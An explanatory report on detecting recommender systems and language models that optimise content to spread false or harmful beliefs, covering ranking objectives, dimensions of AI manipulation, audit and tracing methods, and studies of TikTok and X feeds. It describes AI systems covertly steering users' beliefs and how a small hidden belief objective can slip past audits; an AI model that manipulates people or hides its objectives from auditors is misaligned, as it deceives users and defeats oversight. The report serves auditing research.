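# Detecting AI Systems That Optimise Content to Spread False or Harmful Beliefs

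## Optimising for belief and optimising for engagement

AI systems shape what people believe in two main ways. Recommender systems, the software behind the feeds of X, TikTok, YouTube and Facebook, choose which posts each user sees and in what order. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text on request. Both can spread false beliefs, such as that a vaccine causes infertility, or harmful ones, such as that a sick person should stop taking a medicine that works.

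Some systems spread a false or harmful belief because an operator built or instructed them to. Others optimise for engagement, and the belief spreads because posts containing it hold people's attention. A user who finds a false health story at the top of a feed cannot tell which has happened, and often an investigator cannot either. The distinction matters because a platform can deal with a side effect by changing how it ranks posts, whereas a deliberate campaign calls for closing accounts and perhaps legal action.

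### Three objectives

An objective is the quantity that a system tries to make as large as possible. Engagement optimisation means choosing content to maximise predicted user actions such as clicks, viewing time, likes and shares. Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly in this way, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. For each post, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each kind of action. The ranker multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

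S(x, u) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(x, u)

Here x is the post, u the user, pₖ the predicted probability of action k, and wₖ the value that the platform attaches to that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the weights that X, then still called Twitter, released in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 10% chance of a repost and a 40% chance of a like therefore scores 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.57, and almost half of that comes from the reply, the least likely action. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that the 2023 formula also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". The weights change often, and in the set that X published in August 2026, a reply counts for only 5.0. No term in the sum measures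 whether the post is true or what the user thinks after reading it.

Spread optimisation means choosing or writing content to maximise how many people a given claim reaches. Let C be a set of claims, for example every version of the infertility story, and let π be the system's way of choosing or writing content. The objective is the expected number of people who see at least one item from the set:

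R(C, π) = Σᵤ P(u sees at least one item that carries a claim in C, given π)

Each person who sees the story counts once, no matter how many times they see it or whether they believe it or laugh at it.

Belief optimisation means choosing or writing content to maximise how far people move towards a given belief. If b(u, q) is how strongly user u believes proposition q on a scale from 0 to 100, the value of showing post x is the expected belief after exposure minus the belief before:

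ΔB(x, u) = E[b(u, q) after seeing x] − b(u, q) before seeing x

Researchers can measure a shift in belief with surveys. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, uses this shift as the near-term, measurable effect of manipulation. A control group helps because people's answers drift between two surveys even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

A company can pursue any of these objectives without writing it into the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform "maximises" something: the goals of the whole company, such as revenue or daily users; the goals of a team over six to twelve months; the measures used to decide whether to launch a new feature after a test of a week or two; and the ranking function itself. Suppose a team kept a pure engagement formula but launched only changes that raised support for one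 candidate. The feed would increasingly favour that candidate, but an outsider who read the formula would see only measures of engagement, such as clicks and likes.

### Two posts

In an invented example of the detection problem, a ranker has one free place in a feed and two posts to choose from. Post A is a holiday photograph and post B makes a false health claim.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Effect on belief in the false claim |
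|---|---|---|
| A, holiday photograph | 0.30 | none |
| B, false health claim | 0.20 | +4 points |
| B with a more gripping headline | 0.35 | +4 points |

When B's predicted engagement is 0.20, the engagement ranker shows A and the belief ranker shows B. If someone rewrites B's headline and its predicted engagement rises to 0.35, both rankers show B. An observer watching the feed then cannot tell which ranker chose the post, however many cases like this they see. A test has to find or build cases where the two objectives favour different posts.

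Comparing A and B also doesn't distinguish a ranker that optimises for spread from one that optimises for belief. The spread ranker would choose B in both rounds too, since A carries no claim. To tell them apart, an investigator needs another post, such as a crude joke version of the health claim that people share eagerly but hardly anyone believes. The spread ranker would prefer the joke, while the belief ranker would still choose B.

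A ranker that optimises for both engagement and belief is harder to detect. Suppose it adds 0.01 to a post's engagement score for every point of belief the post moves. B, which has an engagement of 0.20 and moves belief by four points, then scores 0.24 and still loses to A at 0.30, so an auditor who tested only this pair would wrongly clear the system. B would win against a harmless post with an engagement of 0.22. In general, a weight of λ per point lets B overtake a more engaging post only if the gap in engagement is smaller than 4λ. An auditor therefore needs to test many pairs of posts with nearly equal engagement to detect a small weight on belief.

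Even a clear departure from the engagement order has innocent explanations. Auditors usually have to estimate a platform's predictions from past likes and shares, and an error in the estimate can look like a hidden goal. Platforms also add terms that have nothing to do with persuasion. Cunningham and colleagues say that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms and adjustments, many of them scores for quality. For example, YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen. A case for belief optimisation therefore has to show that posts favouring the proposition gain places, while otherwise similar posts opposing it do not.

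### Effect, objective and intention

Public debate about feeds and chatbots often conflates three findings that need different evidence. The first is a harmful effect, meaning that people saw more of a false or harmful claim, or believed it more, than they would have otherwise. The second is an objective that rewards this effect, so that the system scores higher when people adopt the belief. The third is an intention, which only a person or an organisation has, meaning that somebody wanted the belief to spread, or knew that it would and went ahead.

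The objective of spreading a harmful belief and the effect of spreading it can each occur alone. Suppose post B persuades readers of a harmful belief and also has a gripping headline. A ranker that optimises for engagement will spread the belief by showing B, but only because B gets clicks. It would keep showing B if the post stopped convincing anyone but got as many clicks. A ranker that optimises for belief has the objective without the effect if its posts convince nobody.

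Claims about effects also depend on the baseline, and changing it can reverse a result. Researchers say a ranking system amplifies content when the content appears more often than it would under a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues recount 2020 experiments in which moving some users to a chronological feed raised the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Against that baseline, the ordinary ranking reduced exposure to such sources. But the ordinary ranking used quality terms as well as engagement terms, so the experiments are weak evidence about engagement ranking alone, and many of the workshop's participants had found that content with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality. Li and Gao use another scoring rule as their baseline. In their data from X, posts linking to low-credibility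 sites received on average about a third as many views as posts linking to mainstream outlets, but they argue that the low-credibility posts would have received even fewer under the other rule.

### Four dimensions of manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons and evidence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes it along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper focuses mainly on systems that manipulate people even though their designers never wanted them to.

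A system has an incentive to change people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Analysts look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram of the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward, then checking whether any path from decision to reward runs through a person's beliefs or preferences. The belief ranker obviously has such a path. For a simple engagement ranker, the path runs through the click, though a recommender that plans over many sessions may also gain by changing its users. Analysts can't rely on the written objective alone, because a language model can learn manipulative habits from its training text. They also can't tell whether a system manipulates people just from whether it has the incentive. Training may never have found the manipulative strategy, and a system without the incentive could, very rarely, manipulate somebody by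 chance.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about minds, and they distinguish the system's intent from that of its designers, who remain responsible for what they build. One proposed test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence over the person. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would include accidents. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also argues that intent separates incidental manipulation from a systematic pattern, which matters because the law refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques.

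Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been open to persuasion. Some definitions centre on secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. But almost every recommender system meets this condition, because hardly anyone understands how feeds work. Asking users whether they noticed an influence is also unreliable, since they may misunderstand the system and being asked encourages them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful proxy but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

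Assessing harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition, under which an action harms a person if she would on balance have been better off without it. A change in her beliefs is not enough to show harm. People change their minds all the time, and a news feed that keeps them informed should change their beliefs, so someone has to decide which changes are bad.

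When both rankers show B, they differ on only two of the four dimensions, incentives and intent, which are the hardest for an outsider to observe. Covertness and harm are the same in both cases, because the user is equally unaware of either ranker and the false health claim does the same damage whichever one chose it.

### Audits, tracing and simulation

In a behavioural audit, investigators infer how a system works from its outputs under controlled inputs. On social platforms, they often use sock-puppet (fake) accounts. They give several accounts the same history except for one trait, such as the party whose posts they like, let them scroll on the same schedule, record every post and compare the feeds. Other auditors scrape posts automatically or ask volunteers to share what they see. With a chatbot, auditors ask the same question many times and vary one detail. An audit can establish a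 harmful effect on what people see, but measuring an effect on belief requires human participants, because fake accounts hold no beliefs. An audit can also support a conclusion about whether a system optimises for belief or engagement if its inputs include cases where the two objectives would lead to different outputs, but it cannot establish what anyone intended. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) makes the general point that tests of outputs show how a system behaves but do not establish why.

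Access to the code only partly closes that gap. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the running code relies on something X had withheld. For example, X withheld the working values of 30 ranking weights, which are all set to zero in the public code. An outsider could therefore list the actions that X predicts without knowing which ones it rewards. Publishing the weights would only partly solve this problem, because outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it releases.

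Content tracing means following content back to the system, account or organisation that produced it, and forward to where it appeared. An investigator might start from one post, collect near-copies, and compare posting times, links and account details for signs of coordination, where accounts work towards a shared goal while appearing independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes three technical aids: watermarks, which are machine-readable signatures inside the content; metadata that record where a file came from; and logs of a model's outputs, which a developer can compare with a suspicious text. All have gaps. Skilled operators can remove watermarks, comparing logs scales badly and raises privacy concerns, and tracing content to a person is especially hard if anyone can download and run the model. Tracing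 is still the method best placed to find intention, because it may lead to a written instruction to make people believe something. Tracing forward shows where the content appeared and how many views it received, but not what viewers came to believe.

Researchers can simulate a platform, which lets them change one part and hold the rest fixed. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker, trained it on posts about the 2024 US election, and adjusted three parameters until the simulated numbers of replies resembled the real ones. They released 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 mainstream posts into the model, a hundred times for each scoring rule. A rule that withheld posts unless their predicted replies and quotes reached a threshold cut the low-credibility share of exposure by about 3% to 8%, depending on the threshold. When only the weights were changed, 74.3% of the 2,083 combinations shifted exposure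 towards low-credibility posts. Such a simulation can show what effects an objective would have if the model is right, but not that a company uses that objective, let alone that anyone there wants those effects. Li and Gao also had to calculate exposure with a formula, because the data do not record who saw which post, and their simulation does not model users' beliefs.

### What counts as false, and as harmful

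"False" and "harmful" need separate standards because neither implies the other. A wrong date in a film review harms nobody, and a true statement can mislead badly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells him about real crashes that happened recently.

Fact-checkers are the obvious judges of falsehood, along with scientific and medical bodies on matters such as vaccines. They assess individual claims after they have been made, so no verdict exists when a ranker first scores a new post. Researchers therefore often rate the source. Li and Gao count a post as low-credibility if every listed site it links to appears on Iffy+, which combines the work of several fact-checking organisations. They picked their list of mainstream outlets by hand, and Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news sources, gives most of those outlets a high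 or very high mark for factual reporting. The method is quick and other researchers can repeat it. But it labelled only 2.2% of the posts in their data, since most posts contain no link. It also counts an accurate article on an Iffy+ site as low-credibility and misses lies in posts without links.

Harm is a matter of values, and several parties claim the right to define it. Legislators have the strongest claim. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms (those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess risks that include illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health and minors. An auditor can use that list. Users sometimes have a say, as when Facebook surveyed them on whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Platforms also write their own rules, which outsiders cannot always read. Bekavac and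 Mayer found no definition of "spam" or "low quality" in X's release, although the code can remove posts that X's language model Grok has marked as spam. A label's name is also poor evidence of what it covers. They point to files from Meta's AI agent Muse in which a "safety blocklist" contains the addresses of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

An audit is easier to trust if its designers fix both standards before collecting data. They can then report a measurement, for example that a feed showed more posts from sites on a named list than a chronological feed did, and argue separately that this endangered public health. A reader who rejects that argument can still use the measurement.

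### The evidence on AI manipulation

Bengio and colleagues find solid evidence that AI systems can influence people's beliefs in the laboratory, but much less evidence of this outside it. In experiments, AI systems change people's stated beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans do. In a study with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by humans. Such influence can also do good. In another study, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later.

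The review, published in February 2026, reports only limited systematic evidence from outside the laboratory that AI manipulation is widespread or works better than what humans write. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found little sign that people shared the content widely, and only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is identified as AI-generated. The 1% figure is uncertain because it depends on somebody recognising the content as AI-generated. In a study the review cites, people mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time.

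Bengio and colleagues offer reasons why the laboratory effects may be smaller in practice. In real life, people have more to lose from a wrong belief and hear competing views, and distributing content to them often costs more than producing it. Researchers also do not yet know whether AI systems are as good at instilling false beliefs as true ones. Bengio and colleagues also call for more work on AI systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms. A feed that distributes a claim for free removes the cost that, by their account, limits manipulation.

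## TikTok's feed in the 2024 US election

A recommender picks almost all the videos in TikTok's "For You" feed. This makes a political lean easier to attribute to the platform than on YouTube, where people mostly choose their next video themselves. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 sock-puppet accounts from 30 April to 11 November 2024 to look for a lean during the presidential campaign. Republican accounts received more videos favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. An engagement ranker could produce the same result if Republican videos held people's attention better, so the audit is evidence about TikTok's objective only if the researchers can rule out that explanation.

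### Giving an account a party

Each week the researchers set up 21 new accounts, each on its own phone: nine Democratic, nine Republican and three neutral. They faked the phones' locations, dividing the partisan accounts equally between New York, Texas and Georgia and placing the neutral ones in Georgia. They registered every account with an age between 22 and 24.

Each account's party was set only by the videos it watched. At the start, a Democratic account played up to 50 recent videos from each of eight Democratic channels, for one minute per video, and a Republican account did the same with Republican channels. To make the two sets comparable, the researchers paired each Democratic channel with a Republican one that had similar numbers of followers and likes. Neutral accounts skipped this stage. After a pause, the accounts spent six days on the "For You" feed, each watching ten videos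 an hour for up to ten seconds per video. This limit was the same for every video, including those attacking the account's own party, so the accounts' behaviour in the feed cannot explain a difference between the parties.

### Measuring the skew

Of the 176,252 different videos in the feeds, 40,264 had an English transcript, and the main analysis covers only these. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and GPT-4) classified each video by majority vote, using its transcript, as political or not, and each political video as supporting or attacking either party, or neutral. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), reports 8,744 political videos. In a test on 500 transcripts, the models' majority vote on partisan stance matched that of three politics students 95.7%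 of the time. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned cases, was lower at 0.784, so the models were probably weaker on the rarer stances.

The students also watched samples of videos without transcripts. Fewer of these were political, but the political ones split between the parties in about the same way.

Each account then gets a score for the lean of its feed:

L = (R − D) / P

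Here R is the number of recommended videos that support Republicans or attack Democrats, D is the number that support Democrats or attack Republicans, and P is the total number of political videos. An account whose feed contained 50 Republican-aligned, 20 Democratic-aligned and 30 neutral political videos would score (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.3.

The study describes skew as the average score of Republican accounts minus that of Democratic accounts, but the reported skew of about 0.2 fits the sum of the two averages. Republican accounts received 11.8 percentage points more own-side content than Democratic accounts did (11.5 in the abstract), and Democratic accounts received 7.5 points more content from the other side. These differences add up to 19.3 points, or 0.193. Subtraction would also give an even-handed feed a high score. If both groups leaned 0.3 towards their own party, the difference would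 be 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6, while the sum would be zero.

The second gap consists mostly of attacks. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at 5.8%. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%. The 7.5-point gap compares Democratic accounts with Republican ones, which is easy to misread. Democratic accounts' feeds moved further towards the Democrats as the election approached, but Republican feeds moved towards the Republicans by more. Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests*, for example, wrongly reported that Democratic accounts were more likely to see Republican posts than Democratic ones.

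### Topics and false claims

A partisan skew in TikTok's feed does not show that the videos are false. An anti-Democratic video may accurately report a politician's voting record, and a Democrat who sees it may be better informed.

The 2025 version of the paper includes a small, separate check for misinformation. Ibrahim and colleagues collected 20,950 headlines that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had rated as false or unfounded. They converted the headlines and video transcripts into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and counted the transcripts that were similar to any headline. At a similarity of 0.7 or more, 0.78% of anti-Democratic videos matched, compared with 0.09% of anti-Republican ones. This ninefold difference in rates reflects about 15 anti-Democratic videos and one anti-Republican video. At 0.8, only anti-Democratic and neutral videos matched, and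 the neutral ones matched more often.

The method also measures the wrong thing in some cases. A video that debunks a false headline resembles it about as closely as a video that repeats it, and a false claim that neither site has checked has no headline to match. The authors call the analysis exploratory and ask for larger collections of false claims about the election. The analysis provides no good evidence that TikTok favoured falsehoods, and it is too crude to show that they were rare.

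The topics of the videos differed more clearly. Among the partisan videos that Democratic accounts saw, 58.9% of those on foreign policy and 56.9% of those on the Gaza conflict took the Republican side. For Republican accounts, the highest share taking the Democratic side was only 25.0%, on abortion. Republican-aligned videos were more likely to deal with immigration and foreign policy, and Democratic-aligned ones with abortion and climate change. McSweeney (2026), in *TikToking To Voters?*, found a similar division in 680 videos from the two campaigns' own accounts, where Trump concentrated on the economy, immigration and crime and Harris gave more attention to abortion. Accounts thus tended to see the other side's videos on the topics that side covered most.

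### Whether engagement explains the skew

To test the engagement explanation, Ibrahim and colleagues built artificial feeds. For each week, they pooled all the videos their accounts had seen so far and drew as many as an account had watched that week. Videos with more engagement had a higher chance of selection. They repeated the draw 100 times and calculated the partisan lean of the result. If engagement explained the skew, the artificial feeds should have leaned Republican about as strongly as the real ones.

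The researchers tried 13 measures of engagement. Four describe the video (plays, likes, shares and comments), four describe the channel (followers, total likes, number of videos and whether TikTok has verified it), and three combine these. The last two are likes and comments per recommendation, which they added because a video that TikTok promotes will collect more likes whatever its quality. They ran each measure once ignoring the video's age and twice favouring recent videos, which makes 39 models, although the figure in the paper's main text is 48. All 39 artificial feeds leaned less towards the Republicans than the real ones, and many leaned towards the Democrats.

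A regression approached the question from another side:

Y(i, b) = α + β·Dem(b) + γ·X(i, b) + δ(b) + λ(w) + ε(i, b)

Y is 1 if video i takes the opposite side from account b, and Dem is 1 if the account is Democratic. X contains the engagement measures and other controls, such as the number of videos the account watched, and λ allows for differences between weeks. The coefficient β is the extra chance that a Democratic account is shown an opposing video. The paper reports that the gap survived these controls. In the equation as printed, though, δ would absorb β, because δ is a separate constant for each account and an account never changes party. The model used for the estimates was presumably slightly different.

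These tests count against a simple version of the engagement explanation, in which TikTok shows everyone whatever is popular. But an engagement ranker predicts what each user will do. Suppose an anti-Democratic video gets likes only from Republicans, while Democrats watch it to the end because it makes them angry. A ranker that rewards viewing time would probably show it to Democrats despite its modest public like count. TikTok doesn't publish how long people watch each video, and none of the 39 models includes viewing time.

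If Democrats engaged unusually often with Republican videos, there should be many Democratic comments under them. The researchers found that Democratic comments made up 8.5% of those under Republican-aligned videos, while Republican comments made up 12.9% of those under Democratic-aligned videos, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some evidence against the angry-viewer explanation, though people who watch in anger may not stop to comment.

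Ibrahim and colleagues also calculated how large a hidden engagement advantage would have to be to produce the observed skew. The largest Republican advantage in their public measures, in a combined score of plays, likes, shares and comments, would need to be at least 9.4 times as large, so a hidden measure resembling the public ones is an unlikely explanation. However, viewing time may not resemble the public measures. The calculation also assumes that Republican videos have the same advantage with every user, so it doesn't cover the case of the angry Democrat.

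Other researchers have found differences in engagement that could help explain the skew. McSweeney reports that Trump's videos consistently drew more engagement than Harris's, and *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025), an analysis of 51,680 political videos, found more engagement with toxic and partisan content. Both use public engagement, which Ibrahim and colleagues controlled for, so the skew is larger than public engagement can explain. Nobody outside TikTok can yet say how much of it the company's own engagement predictions would explain.

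### How TikTok amplifies ordinary interests

A recommender can treat two groups differently without any political purpose, and an audit using harmless interests gives an idea of how large such differences can be. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 accounts between June and August 2024. Some were set up to show an interest in gaming, some in food and some in both. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to judge whether it matched the account's interests. If the video matched, the account liked it, watched it again up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise the account moved on after 5% to 10% of the video.

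The authors used a statistical test to find the point at which matching videos started to become more frequent.

| Interest | Average number of videos before amplification began | Share of matching videos over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 65.7 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Gaming and food | 93.2 | 67.2% |

The journal version, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), also reports that amplification typically starts within the first 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of viewing. One baseline is the share of food videos that TikTok showed to accounts interested only in gaming. This share was between 2.3% and 3.6% in the first five gaming runs, so an interest in food raised it at least fourteenfold.

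Gaming accounts ended up with 15 percentage points more matching content than food accounts, even though both followed the same script. This gap is larger than the 11.5 points between Republican and Democratic accounts, though nobody suspects TikTok of trying to promote gaming. Baumann and colleagues suggest that users may engage more with gaming content, that there may be more of it, or that it may be easier for the recommender to identify. The comparison with politics is loose, since the gaming figures are shares of all videos and the partisan figures are shares of political ones. Still, the gaming result shows that accounts that behave identically can receive different amplification, so the partisan gap alone is weak evidence of a political objective.

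### Explanations that survive

Differences in supply could account for much of the skew. The accounts saw 1,949 different anti-Democratic videos and 1,177 anti-Republican ones, according to the 2025 version of the paper. If American creators uploaded videos in the same proportion, even a neutral recommender would have shown more attacks on Democrats. But TikTok had already selected these videos, so the counts reflect both supply and ranking. The artificial feeds have the same weakness, because they draw only on videos that the accounts saw. Separating the two would require a random sample of all uploaded political videos, which the researchers did not have.

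The topics of the videos also suggest that supply is an explanation. A recommender may detect that an account likes videos about foreign policy but not which side it prefers. If most videos on the subject are Republican-aligned, a Democratic account will then see a lot of Republican content. The same recommender might detect that an account likes videos about Democrats and show it both praise and attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues tested something close to this and found that accounts that had watched more attack videos at the start did not go on to receive more of them. The size of a creator's following predicted attack videos better, and the researchers attribute the surplus of attacks to supply.

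The choice of starting channels is another possible cause. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to politicians or official political bodies, such as members of Congress, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may have learned that one group of accounts liked official politicians and the other liked commentators. The Republican accounts' starting videos also contained somewhat more attacks, though the difference was not statistically significant. Heavier training cannot explain why the Republican accounts' feeds leaned further, because those accounts watched fewer starting videos, on average about 310 to 320 compared with 340 to 380 for Democratic accounts.

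Paid advertising contributed almost nothing. TikTok bans political advertisements, and the accounts met only ten that the models labelled as political. One took a side, and the audit excluded all ten before calculating the skew. The ban may still matter indirectly, since campaigns that cannot buy advertisements depend on the recommender and on creators who support them. But it applies to both parties, and the audit did not test whether one adapted to it better.

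The remaining explanation is deliberate weighting, in which somebody at TikTok raised the rank of Republican videos or lowered that of Democratic ones. The audit is compatible with this but offers no specific evidence for it. Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, quotes Zaki as saying that the study documents "a pattern in outcomes, not intent". Tests on pairs of videos with equal predicted engagement could provide evidence of deliberate weighting, but only TikTok has those predictions. Even proof might not lead to legal consequences in the United States, where the First Amendment gives platforms wide freedom to choose what they show.

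The audit also does not show whether the skew affected voters. Rahwan told Dolan that the group measured exposure and cannot say whether it changed anyone's vote.

### How far to trust scripted accounts

TikTok rejected the findings in a statement that Truthout reprinted, saying the experiment "does not reflect how people actually use TikTok" because real users shape their feeds and have more than a dozen tools for doing so. This is partly right. Real feeds might be less skewed than the measured ones, because a Democrat who dislikes anti-Democratic videos can swipe past them at once or tell TikTok to show fewer, and the scripted accounts did neither. But the Democratic and Republican accounts were equally artificial, so TikTok's objection doesn't explain why their feeds differed.

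The study's comparison with real users is weaker than the researchers suggest. They surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that content favouring their party had increased. But the survey asked about the 12 months since March 2024, which extend well past the election, so respondents may have been describing the news after Trump's victory. The researchers also had no record of what respondents' feeds contained.

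The length of a session can change an audit's result considerably. In the TikTok audit, political content jumped after the starting videos and then declined as the accounts watched more of the feed. Suppose a hypothetical feed gives Republican accounts 40% own-side content and Democratic accounts 30% for the first 150 videos, then gives both 20%. An auditor who stops after 150 videos finds a gap of 10 points, but the gap shrinks to 2.5 points if the auditor continues to 600 videos, where the averages are 25% and 22.5%.

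Ibrahim and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by matching each Republican account with a Democratic one in the same state and week and cutting the longer record to the length of the shorter. Neither party therefore had longer sessions, but length still varied from pair to pair. They had planned to require at least 500 videos per account and lowered the minimum to 150 when the accounts watched fewer than expected, though the average was about 880. Reporting the skew separately for the first 150 videos and for later ones would show whether it lasts.

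The number of channels an account watches or follows also matters, because one unusual channel can skew the whole feed if the account starts with only a few. With eight starting channels, each supplies about an eighth of TikTok's information about the account. The risk would be greater with two channels and much smaller with 80. Running more accounts doesn't solve the problem if they are all trained on the same small pool, as they were here, with only 12 channels per party over the whole period. The 323 runs give a precise estimate of how TikTok treated viewers of those channels, but they are much less informative about Democrats and Republicans in general.

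Scripts also differ in the signals they send. Baumann and colleagues' accounts kept liking and following, and they continued to see a lot of matching content, while the election accounts only watched, and they saw less political content over time. Using language-model agents to run audits can make this behaviour more like that of real people, but someone still has to decide which content the agents should like.

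Platforms try to remove fake accounts, which affects which accounts remain in the data. Ibrahim and colleagues started 567 runs and kept 323, or 57%, after losing others to TikTok's bot detection and internet failures. TikTok removed every account that Baumann and colleagues ran without an assigned interest, so they had no neutral baseline. If accounts with certain viewing habits are easier to detect, the remaining accounts may not be typical of those the researchers created.

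Both audits describe TikTok as it was in 2024, when it belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. That April, Congress passed a bill requiring ByteDance to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. The service went offline briefly and was back by 20 January 2025. The election audit had ended by then, because TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November. Baumann and colleagues warn that TikTok updates its feed algorithm often and that their auditing code may not work on newer versions. The 2024 skew therefore does not show whether the feed favours either party today.

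## X's feed and its users' political views

The TikTok audit did not show whether a feed changes its users' opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this on X's users in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They used a setting that let every user choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"), which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

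### Switching the algorithm on and off

The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers asked which feed each person already used, randomly assigned everyone to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks and answer a second survey. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. The researchers measured the effect of switching the algorithm on by comparing people who left the chronological feed with people who stayed on it, and measured the effect of switching it off by making the same comparison among people who had started on the algorithmic feed.

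| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on, in points (95% confidence interval) | Effect of switching off, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
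| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the last column differs significantly from zero. The first row covers issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. It averages individual scores between 0 and 1, so its result does not mean that 4.7% of people changed their priorities.

The confidence intervals are wide, so the effect on views of the Trump investigations could be less than one point or more than ten. A study with many outcomes will also find some effects by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. This shift is small but unlikely to be due to chance. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.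 The estimates also include those who did not, so they slightly understate the effect of actually using the algorithm.

Neither switch changed people's party identification or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. The estimate for switching on was −0.004 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks, though they cite another experiment on X in which researchers changed affective polarisation by moving hostile political posts up or down the feed. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

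These are effects on opinions, which can change without anyone coming to believe something false. For example, someone can object to the investigations into Trump while knowing all the facts about them.

### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. Some users like these posts and follow the accounts, whose posts then also appear in their chronological feed. When they switch the algorithm off, they stop getting new suggestions but still follow those accounts.

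Evidence for this comes from a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts a participant would see under each setting, so the researchers could examine people's chronological feeds even if they had spent the summer on the algorithmic one. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched the algorithm on later had chronological feeds with 9.0 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts than those who stayed on it (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference before the experiment. But this estimate comes from a small group, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end and most participants had started on the algorithmic feed.

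The averages also fit the explanation that the algorithm moves people early and they then stay where they are. If so, newcomers should catch up with old users. After seven weeks of the algorithm, the people who had switched it on scored 42.5% on Republican priorities, close to the 43% to 44% of people who had been using it all along. But people choose their own feed, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Those on the chronological feed were older and more educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for these traits did not change the results, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as how much people want to control what they see.

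The same mechanism may explain a well-known null result. In the 2020 experiments at Meta, users who switched to a chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change over the study period. These experiments tested the effect of turning the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either, so they leave open whether the algorithm had changed users' views earlier. People who stop using Facebook altogether also stop seeing the accounts they follow, and a 2018 experiment in which people did this found that it reduced polarisation.

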